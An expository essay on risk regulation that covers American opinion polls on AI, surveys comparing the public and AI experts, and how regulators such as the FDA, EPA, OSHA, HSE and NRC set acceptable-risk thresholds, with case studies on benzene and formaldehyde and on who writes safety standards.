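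The argument is strong where people are wrong about facts, but it is less clear that their errors explain the spending. In the 2013 survey, participants wanted cars to be five to eight times safer, but were on average roughly content with the risk from pesticides. This is almost the opposite of how Breyer and Sunstein describe the public, although 75 people recruited online cannot represent the voters of the 1980s. *Risk Within Reason* also mentions a cause that involves no error, which is that people who don't pay for a reduction in risk have an incentive to ask for too much of it. For example, a family living beside a waste dump may understand the odds and still want somebody else to spend $9.3 million to reduce the risk.

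### American opinion about AI

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Of these, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

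Many more people have started to use AI. Roughly a quarter of American adults now use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), yet 40 per cent expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16 per cent expect a positive one. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people fear AI, because otherwise wider use should have reassured some of them by now. However, people who use a chatbot to write letters may still feel that they don't understand the systems that frighten them.

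Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September that AI might threaten human survival, though people were much more worried that humans would use AI to harm others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 200, about the same as the superforecasters' estimate, could reasonably be very concerned, so the poll does not show that 73 per cent think extinction likely. Concern does not always mean opposition either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

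Liberals and conservatives have quickly diverged in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried in 2023. By September 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61 per cent, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed. Cultural theory could explain why people who distrust big business would fear a technology that big companies control. It has more trouble explaining why the two groups were so close in 2023, when big companies already controlled AI.

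Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most other countries about how AI will affect jobs and online disinformation, according to a 32-country survey in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026).

### Where AI experts agree with the public

The largest comparison of the two groups is a 2024 survey by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, published as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom they found among the authors and speakers at 21 conferences.

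| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Very worried that AI will give people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very worried about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
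| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI, but about as worried on several specific issues. Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The experts were more pessimistic about jobs for truck drivers, with 62 per cent expecting AI to reduce the number of these jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

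Researchers in Germany found a similar gap when they asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 AI researchers, most of them working in Germany, to rate short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the risk at 35 on average and the experts at 19. The public rated the developments as slightly useless (−5), while the experts rated them as moderately useful (15).

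When judging whether a development would be good overall, the experts also gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. Giving people more accurate information about the risks would not remove this difference. The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did. The experts thought it was more likely to improve people's health, but also more likely to favour certain groups.

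The gap may reflect gender as well as expertise. Men made up 78 per cent of the German study's experts and about half of its public sample. In the American survey, 53 per cent of male experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30 per cent of female experts. Experts' views also varied with their employer. Sixty per cent of the university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies.

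Experts who study AI's dangers might give different answers from experts who build it. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of 272 experts which three risks worried them most, only 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. People relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked eighth among these worries but 20th of 24 in the panel's severity ratings. The researchers think the experts may have had concerns that the severity ratings did not capture. If so, the experts, like the League's members, worried about more than the official measure of harm covered.

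Studies that rate AI on the old dimensions of dread and the unknown are hard to find. Brauner and colleagues used the psychologists' general approach but asked about risk and benefit, not dread, control or newness. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also draws on the psychological research, and on cultural theory, but uses them to sort American adults into groups by their views of AI. AI might score high on both dimensions, as nuclear power did in 1978, because it is new and many people fear losing control of it. But the scores may vary by use, since people may dread a program that breaks into computer networks but not a chatbot that suggests recipes. Researchers could ask about each use separately. When they asked separately about uranium mining, nuclear waste transport and reactor accidents, they still found the same two dimensions.

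## How safe is safe enough, and where do the numbers come from?

A regulator who knows how large a risk is and how people feel about it still has to decide whether to allow it. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared three ways of deciding: trusting professional judgement, comparing the risk with risks people already accept, and formally analysing costs and benefits. Regulators also use precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete.

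Professional judgement is the most familiar way to set a safety standard. An engineer who designs a bridge decides how much stronger than necessary to make it, using her training, experience and her profession's written codes. She knows what is practical, but a stronger bridge costs more, and her expertise doesn't determine how much taxpayers should spend to avoid a death. Professionals make this trade-off anyway, often without stating it, so outsiders find it hard to dispute.

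Starr's method is one way of comparing a risk with those people already accept. Another is to compare added radiation with the natural background, on the grounds that a small addition to what people have always lived with cannot matter much. Such comparisons give definite answers, but they rely on Starr's assumption about present risks and consider each new risk separately. If a hundred new risks each added 1 per cent to someone's chance of dying this year, together they would double it.

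In a formal analysis, the analyst lists the options, estimates what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and usually converts everything to money. If a guard rail costs $3 million and should prevent two deaths, it is worth building if preventing a death is worth more than $1.5 million. Anyone can see the assumptions and change them. But someone has to choose the value of preventing a death, and the total does not show who gains and who loses.

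Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, objects to judging a technology by its total benefit to society. A landfill may make a large region slightly better off and a few families beside it much worse off. Many economists would approve if the winners gained enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they paid. Fischhoff proposes instead that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Taken literally, this rule would give a single household a veto unless somebody compensated it. Fischhoff concedes that regulators can't interview everyone a technology affects, so they would have to find out what trade-offs most people would accept.

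All of these methods can go wrong if people ask only whether a risk is acceptable and ignore the alternatives. As Fischhoff and colleagues point out, people accept a risk as part of an option they choose over others. An operation that kills 1 patient in 50 may be acceptable if the disease would otherwise kill half of all patients. If a new drug works as well and kills only 1 in 1,000, the operation is no longer acceptable, although its risk hasn't changed.

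### Acting before the evidence is complete

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rule is fairly mild because it lets governments consider costs. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) takes a similar position on dangers at work. Stricter versions of the principle require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe.

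Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid almost everything, including precautions. A country that refuses to build reactors may burn more coal, which also kills people. Defenders can reply that the principle helps governments decide which mistake to fear more. Wrongly banning a new refrigerant might cost manufacturers some sales, while wrongly allowing one could damage the ozone layer for decades, as CFCs did. A government that doesn't know which mistake it is making has good reason to prefer the ban. The reply is much less convincing when the ban could also cause many deaths.

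### From zero to one in a million

In 1958 the US Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, a strict precautionary rule forbidding any food additive that causes cancer in animals, however small the dose. The reasoning was that scientists could not identify a safe dose of such a chemical, although they could for many ordinary poisons.

The rule did not let regulators compare options. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Diabetics and dieters had few alternatives, and Congress blocked the ban. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not seem to occur in people.

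In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give their animals drugs that cause cancer if inspectors found no residue in the meat. But chemists kept developing more sensitive tests, which could detect smaller residues, so the FDA had to decide how small a residue it could ignore.

The FDA's 1973 proposal set the acceptable cancer risk at 1 in 100 million, according to *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* (National Academies Press). The figure came from a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and W. R. Bryan on testing whether chemicals cause cancer. By 1979, after public comments, the agency had raised it to 1 in a million. Both figures are judgements about when a risk is small enough to ignore.

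No experiment could directly confirm that a chemical meets either level. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3 million animals without a single tumour to support a claim of 1 in a million. In practice they give high doses to perhaps 50 animals in each group and calculate what a low dose would do.

The dose regulators consider safe depends heavily on how they calculate it. Suppose a certain dose causes cancer in 1 animal in 10. By 1979 the FDA was assuming that risk is proportional to dose, so reaching a risk of 1 in a million would require a dose 100,000 times smaller. Mantel and Bryan assumed that risk falls faster than dose, following the tail of a bell curve. Under that assumption, a dose only about 21,000 times smaller brings the risk down to 1 in 100 million. In this example, the FDA raised its acceptable risk 100-fold but allowed only about a fifth as much of the chemical.

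If all 330 million or so Americans had a lifetime risk of 1 in a million from the same chemical, the expected number of extra cancers would be:

330,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 330

Spread over 70 years, this is about 5 cancers a year, in a country where roughly 600,000 people die of cancer annually. At Mantel and Bryan's level there would be about 3 extra cancers in the whole 70 years. The real number would probably be lower still, because regulators usually make cautious assumptions and calculate the risk for people with high exposure. But people are exposed to many chemicals. A thousand of them, each exactly at the one-in-a-million level for everyone, would cause nearly 5,000 cancers a year.

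### Benzene and the other regulators

Other agencies use much higher figures:

| Where the level applies | Lifetime cancer risk | Expected cancers per million people at that level |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, food additives | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| World Health Organization, drinking water | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| EPA, person most exposed to an air pollutant | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workers | about 1 in 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |

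The EPA adopted its figures after losing a court case in 1987. It aims to keep the lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person to about 1 in 10,000, and the risk to as many people as possible to no more than 1 in a million. A high individual risk can still mean few cancers when few people are exposed. If 1,000 people live beside a factory and each has a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes is 0.1.

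A Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia, strongly influenced the workplace level. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that, with no known safe level, employers should reduce exposure as far as was feasible. The Court struck down the rule in 1980 because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. As examples, the leading opinion said that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

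The Court also suggested comparing a risk with other common risks at work. According to 1984 figures, an average American worker's chance of dying in an accident over a 45-year career was about 3 in 1,000. It was 1 or 2 in 1,000 in service industries, compared with 8 to 19 in 1,000 in mining.

OSHA assessed the risk and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The estimated remaining risk was between 5 and 16 in 1,000, well above the level in the Court's example. OSHA has mostly stopped at such levels because going lower was not technically feasible. The ruling made the agency measure risks before regulating them, but put the burden of proof on the regulator, which is the reverse of strict precaution.

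National Academies Press cites a 1988 study by Travis and Hattemer-Frey of chemicals that the government had already regulated. Of those that cause cancer, 70 per cent still had an estimated lifetime risk above 1 in a million, and 30 per cent had a risk above 1 in 10,000. One in a million was never a general standard, and is closer to the level at which American regulators stop worrying than to the level they require. The FDA, for example, allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from PCBs, a group of industrial pollutants, in fish, because the chemicals were everywhere and fish is nourishing.

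### Tolerable, but not acceptable

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into Britain's proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He thought public opinion should influence the decision, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE published its response in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

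HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it more or less as it is. HSE's framework has three bands, based on a person's chance of dying each year from a particular hazard:

| Band | Workers | Public |
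|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in unusual cases | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million |

HSE based the limit for workers on its finding that 1 in 1,000 was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers, such as coal-face miners or roofers, ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, had a higher risk. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, because people living near a plant have less choice. The level of 1 in a million is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which hardly anyone changes their behaviour to avoid.

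The British figures are yearly risks, while the American cancer figures are lifetime risks. A risk of 1 in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years, so Britain's "one in a million" is about 70 times the FDA's.

Between the limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A court defined this as a test that weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The operator can refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Judges have never said exactly what "grossly" means. For high risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, starts with a disproportion factor of 10, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

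ALARP is in effect a cost-benefit analysis that deliberately favours safety. Suppose a new safety valve costs £10 million and should prevent one death, and analysts value preventing a death at £2 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If ALARP applies a factor of 10 to that value, the operator has to spend up to £20 million to prevent the death, so it must install the valve.

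The bands are policy, but the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. That duty applies even to risks that are already broadly acceptable, although ONR will rarely spend its inspectors' time on them. Exceeding the upper limit does not always lead to closure. If an old store of radioactive waste is too dangerous, the waste would still be there after the store was shut, so ONR may have to let the operator continue while it finds a safer arrangement.

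In 2001 HSE extended the framework to all the industries it regulates, but admitted that "these limits rarely bite". The yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit for workers. Most decisions therefore depend on what is reasonably practicable, which is largely a matter of professional judgement. For everyday hazards, inspectors usually check whether the employer follows established good practice.

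### Risk to one person and risk to society

Imagine two chemical plants, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that would kill everyone nearby. One has 10 neighbours and the other has 10,000. Each neighbour has the same individual risk, but an accident at the second plant would be a national disaster. Regulators call the danger of such large events societal risk.

HSE counts more than the deaths from a major accident, which may also make land unusable, force people to move and disrupt political life. It would have liked to add up these harms and multiply them by their probability, but it could not find a satisfactory way, so it looked at other large dangers instead. The Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, improvements had reduced the calculated chance of an accident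 with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year.

Ministers judged the remaining risk at Canvey Island just tolerable, and HSE later used the case to set a general limit. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at any single major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warned that the figure might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a football ground. Because the limit applies to each site separately, Britain could expect such an accident about every 50 years if it had 100 sites exactly at the limit.

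Low average risks can still cause public concern. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some died because landlords had avoided paying for simple safety checks. The average risk did not reflect people's objection to this, so HSE prosecuted or took other action against such landlords.

The NRC also tried to cover both kinds of risk in its 1986 safety goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk for people living nearby, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. To make these goals measurable, the NRC set limits at 0.1 per cent of the risks Americans already faced. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the limit on an average person's risk of being killed by a reactor accident is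 1 in 2 million a year for those living within a mile of the plant. The chance of dying of cancer was about 1 in 500 a year, so the limit on the risk of fatal cancer from the plant is 1 in 500,000 a year for people living within 10 miles.

The cancer limit is supposed to protect society, but it applies to the average risk per person, regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant with 10,000 people within 10 miles could cause one cancer death every 50 years and still meet the limit, while a plant with 1 million people in the same area could cause two a year. Neither limit covers evacuation or lost land, although these were most of the harm at Fukushima, where more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes and radiation killed few people, if any.

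### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Nearly all these levels are powers of ten, which suggests that nobody calculated them precisely. The World Health Organization did not say how it chose 1 in 100,000 for drinking water. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, but it could have defended a factor of five or twenty just as well. The NRC could have chosen 0.2 per cent. Critics can fairly say that regulators sometimes present a choice as a scientific finding.

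Fischhoff thinks that even a well-chosen number would be wrong if regulators applied it to every technology. A worker might live at the factory gate because the housing is cheap and the journey to work is short, while a child lives next door because the parents could not afford to move when the factory opened. They face the same risk, but the worker gets something in return. When the EPA surveyed the risk levels that various institutions used, it could not find one that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff considers this a good sign, because different technologies bring different benefits.

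A fixed level of acceptable risk is arbitrary in much the same way as a speed limit. Nobody can prove that the limit should be 30 miles an hour rather than 31, but drivers know the rule, the police can apply it to everyone, and residents can campaign to change it. Fischhoff accepts that a fixed level of risk would have similar advantages. Designers would have a clear target, regulators could decide once, instead of at every plant, how much risk is ethically acceptable, and the public could judge how well it was protected without learning engineering.

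People have argued about the published numbers and changed some of them. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE kept its general limit of 1 in 10,000 but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Barnes could hardly have objected so precisely if HSE had said only that its experts considered the station safe enough.

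The case for an open number is strongest when people can count the harm, as with deaths in mining, and weaker for very rare accidents. HSE wanted the chance of a large release of radioactivity to be no more than 1 in 10 million for each year a reactor runs, which no operating record could confirm. An operator might meet the target on paper by choosing favourable assumptions. The FDA's change of method shows that the way people calculate a risk can matter as much as the limit, so both need to be open to challenge. ONR does not use its numerical framework for sabotage or theft, because an intelligent attacker plans around the defences. The same difficulty affects thresholds for the misuse of AI.

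British ministers are reconsidering the tolerability framework. In November 2025 a government taskforce found that nuclear regulation had become more "process-heavy" than the risks justified, and in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of its recommendations (Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026)). Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that some promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had meanwhile asked the public to comment on a revision of the principles that contain its numerical targets, and expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)).

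In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, another researcher at the University of Sussex, criticise the reforms. They argue that the government is playing down safety risks and has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The government might dispute that such alternatives exist, but it would have to make the comparison to show that they don't.

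## Who writes safety standards, and where does science end and policy begin?

In the early 1970s, American rules allowed a nuclear plant to expose groups of people living nearby to an average of 170 millirems of radiation a year. Nobody knew how much harm such a small dose would do. In experiments on mice, a dose of about 30,000 millirems doubled the natural rate of mutations. If the damage is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg writes in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that scientists would need about 8 billion mice to detect this increase with 95 per cent confidence. Even 60 per cent confidence would require 195 million.

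They would need so many because chance produces differences as large as the effect. A group of mice expected to have 40,000 mutations will often have 200 more or fewer, a difference of half of 1 per cent. To see the effect clearly, the scientists would need several times as many mutations in each group, and mutations are rare.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions like this, which are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. Some are too expensive to answer. Others concern something too variable to predict, such as what one political leader will do in a crisis. Weinberg also included questions of value, such as which kinds of research deserve the most money. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science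 can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The mouse question may be one that science cannot answer yet. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the damage rises with the square of the dose, which would make the effect of 150 millirems 200 times smaller than if damage were proportional to dose. Biologists who understood how radiation causes mutations might be able to determine the effect without an experiment on 8 billion mice.

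Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends. Experts agreed, for example, that a certain kind of reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine stopped and nothing else intervened, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could fail together. Weinberg wanted scientists to settle what would happen if the rods failed. He preferred formal hearings, in which opposing experts question one another, for deciding whether such a failure was credible. He left choices about values to politics.

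### Assessment and management

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that regulatory agencies clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Assessors find out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the substance people are exposed to, then use the answers to estimate the risk. Managers then decide what to do, taking account of costs, the law and politics.

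Suppose assessors estimate that a solvent will give cancer to 3 in every 10,000 workers who use it. If managers leave it on the market because substitutes are expensive, everyone can see that cost was the reason. If assessment and management were not separate, an agency might be tempted to lower the estimate to 3 in 10 million and say there was nothing to regulate.

People had grounds for this suspicion in the early 1980s. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) reports that EPA defended its 1981 decision not to regulate formaldehyde by appealing to a "science court" made up mostly of industry experts and its own staff. Two years later, congressional investigators disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment to advise the agency. Industry, by contrast, complained that EPA exaggerated risks to justify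 regulation. The council warned that even the perception of such influence would make an assessment lose credibility.

The council knew that assessors could not avoid policy choices altogether. They have to decide how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear, and the council said that this choice has policy implications even when a scientist makes it. The council also rejected a central scientific body to do all the assessments, and left both assessment and regulation to the regulatory agencies. It wanted each agency to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to say which of its conclusions came from science and which from policy.

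### Regulatory science

Sheila Jasanoff argues in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987) and *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that nobody can fix the line between science and policy in advance. The "fifth branch" is scientific advisers, seen as an extra branch of government. On her page *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she says one of the book's main claims is that the line takes shape while advisers are giving their advice.

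Jasanoff's argument begins with the differences between regulatory science and ordinary research, which *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) sets out. A university researcher who is unsure of a result can wait for more data. A regulator often has a legal deadline, and waiting is itself a decision, because the product stays on or off the market in the meantime. Much regulatory science comes from companies and government agencies, which may never publish it. Its authors have to satisfy courts, Congress and journalists as well as other scientists. The methods are often new, and specialists from different fields disagree about what a good study looks like. The result may also cost an industry a lot of money, so people have strong reasons to look for weaknesses in it.

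People in these disputes often do what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary work. *Boundary Work in Regulatory Controversies* retells his example of John Tyndall, a Victorian professor who defended science against its rivals, religion and engineering. Tyndall praised science for its practical usefulness when he compared it with religion, but for seeking truth as an end in itself when he compared it with engineering.

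EPA was just as flexible about its principles for identifying chemicals that cause cancer. When a pesticide manufacturer asked the agency to send the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, EPA emphasised that they were policy. But at the hearings on the same company's pesticides, it asked the judge to accept them as facts. Advisers do boundary work too. In 1990 a committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board reported on which environmental risks the agency should tackle first. The committee said such rankings would always depend partly on values, and that this task involved more policy than its usual work. The journal *Science* headlined its coverage "Counting on Science at EPA", which was the impression the agency wanted to give.

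Labels can also affect who gets to decide. In 1979 the lawyer Thomas McGarity called questions that mix science and policy "science policy", which implies that officials should answer them. Industry objected to how agencies used the idea. The label "risk assessment" became popular afterwards, and it implies that scientists should answer much the same questions.

### When advisers negotiated

Jasanoff argues that scientific advice holds up better when advisers and agencies negotiate the line between science and policy. In the late 1970s, EPA's official advisers criticised the evidence for a proposed limit on ozone in the air. The agency turned to a second group, led by a scientist known to favour strict limits. It also said that the meaning of an "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside its advisers' remit. The oil industry sued, and scientists and policy analysts criticised the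 agency. For the next review, EPA consulted its advisers at least twice and let them discuss what counted as an adverse effect. They supported a method of risk assessment that the earlier advisers had distrusted. EPA had also improved the method by then, as Jasanoff acknowledges, so the discussions may not fully explain the advisers' support.

Her other example of success concerns sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe reactions in people with asthma. A panel of experts working for the FDA first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, scientists and the food industry, the panel decided that labels would not protect people well enough and recommended banning sulfites from some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA imposed the ban and met no serious opposition.

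More court-like procedures worked less well. The FDA convened three scientists to act as judges on the sweetener aspartame. They wanted more tests for brain tumours, but the agency overruled them and approved aspartame. EPA's staff concluded that Alar, a chemical farmers used to regulate plant growth, posed a significant cancer risk. A panel reviewing their work rejected all the animal studies, so EPA asked the manufacturer for new ones, which apparently confirmed that Alar could cause cancer. An environmental group then publicised its own estimate of the risk, based partly on studies the panel had rejected, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar under pressure from consumers.

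Jasanoff relies on only four cases, which she chose herself. Sulfites were also an easier subject than ozone or Alar, since doctors had already reported deaths and salad bars could do without the preservative. More fundamentally, she judges advice largely by whether people accepted it, and a panel could negotiate a conclusion that satisfies everyone but is wrong. The Alar panel may have been right that the early studies were poor, although later tests supported EPA's staff.

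### From rat noses to human risk

Formaldehyde is in plywood glue, permanent-press fabrics and cigarette smoke, and the human body also produces it. In 1979 the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, a research centre funded mainly by chemical companies, reported that formaldehyde caused nasal cancer in rats. *Formaldehyde Science* (Putnam and Graham, 1993) describes the two-year experiment. The cancer developed in 103 of the 206 rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million, 2 of the 210 that breathed 5.6 parts per million, and none of the 210 that breathed 2 parts per million. Mice were much less sensitive, with 2 cases in 60 at the highest level.

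Nobody disputed these counts, but regulators needed to know the risk to people at much lower levels, such as 0.1 parts per million, which the rat experiment could not measure directly. By the 3/n rule, finding no tumours in 210 rats at 2 parts per million shows only that the risk to a rat at that level is probably below about 1 in 70.

Analysts therefore had to choose a curve. A straight line from the 1 per cent of rats with cancer at 5.6 parts per million down to zero gives a risk of about 1 in 6,000 at 0.1 parts per million. But the cancer rate rose about fiftyfold between 5.6 and 14.3, while the dose rose only two and a half times. If the curve is equally steep at low doses, the risk at 0.1 is far smaller.

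They also had to choose how to measure the dose. Researchers at the institute found that about ten times as much formaldehyde became attached to the DNA in rats' noses at 6 parts per million as at 2. One explanation is that mucus and other defences stop most of it at low levels but fail at high ones. In 1984 two of the institute's scientists calculated a person's lifetime cancer risk from breathing 0.1 parts per million, with each measure of dose:

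| Measure of dose | Best estimate | Cautious upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde in the air | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| Formaldehyde reaching the DNA | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 16,000 |

The highest figure is about 34,000 times the lowest, although all four come from the same rats and the same kind of mathematical model. An agency makes a policy choice when it decides whether to use an upper limit, to be sure of protecting people, or a best estimate, to get the most likely answer. Scientists also disagreed about whether to measure the dose in the air or at the DNA, which looks more like a scientific question.

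Some toxicologists thought formaldehyde caused cancer by damaging DNA directly, so that even a tiny dose might do harm. Others thought high doses injured the nose and made its cells divide faster, which gave mutations more chances to occur. The institute's researchers detected no increase in cell division below about 6 parts per million, so on the second theory there might be a safe level. Both processes could also happen together.

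EPA left the DNA measurements out of its 1985 draft assessment. Its Science Advisory Board asked for an independent review, and seven scientists concluded in January 1986 that the measurements were an important first step but not yet a sound basis for calculating risk. Jasanoff treats this as a success, because a credible panel let EPA have the last word. EPA's decision stood until 1991, when its staff decided that the research had improved enough to use. The new measurements lowered the estimated risk to people about sixfold using data from rats and about fiftyfold using data from monkeys.

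Several members of the board's committee liked the new assessment at first. The United Auto Workers union and environmental groups complained that the committee favoured the DNA measurements and lacked experts on disease in human populations. When the committee met again in July 1991, it had three new members, all known to be cautious about using the measurements, and struggled to agree. In its report, the committee asked EPA to present side by side the estimates based on rats, monkeys and people.

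The studies of people did not settle the matter. The largest covered more than 26,500 workers. Among white men exposed to formaldehyde, 201 had died of lung cancer, compared with the 182 the researchers expected. Chance could explain the difference, as could smoking, which the study did not control for. The researchers saw little evidence that formaldehyde had caused the extra deaths. Critics pointed to a clearer excess among workers whose exposure had begun at least 20 years earlier, and accused the researchers of working too closely with industry.

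Putnam and Graham suspect that people judged the DNA measurements partly by their result. Industry welcomed data that lowered the estimated risk, while unions and some regulators distrusted it. If the same methods had raised the estimate, the two sides might have taken opposite positions.

### Who sits on the committee

The formaldehyde committee's experience suggests that adding three people can change what a group of experts says. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has strict rules about whom it appoints. AIHA's *What's Science Got to Do with It* (2017), written by a scientist who has served on three of its working groups, explains that members are mostly academics, with some government researchers. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the agency doesn't pay them for their time. They draft texts in advance, argue over them at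 a ten-day meeting in Lyon and vote on the conclusions. When a group considered formaldehyde in 2004, an expert from the chemical industry's institute could join the discussion but could not write or vote. The group classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, and papers sponsored by the Formaldehyde Council soon disputed the decision. (The agency judges whether a substance is a hazard, so its classification does not say how large the risk is at a given dose.)

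Private standards bodies, by contrast, usually give industry a vote. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. Experts nominated by these bodies write the drafts in technical committees. Many of them work for companies that will use the standard, and their employers generally pay for their time and travel. Committees aim for consensus, meaning that no important group keeps up serious opposition, though some members may still be unhappy. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

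ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards, but governments can write them into law and customers can require them in contracts. A company may therefore have to follow a rule that its competitors helped to write.

Standards committees have good reasons to include industry, because engineers who make a product know how it fails, what a test costs and which requirements a factory can meet. But companies have more money and time for committee work than most consumer groups, and many choices that favour one side look purely technical. For example, a committee writing a test for fumes from chipboard might have to choose between testing the board at 20°C and at 30°C. The cooler test will usually produce lower readings, because warm board gives off more formaldehyde. A manufacturer will notice this at once, but someone who lives in a hot mobile home may never hear about the meeting.

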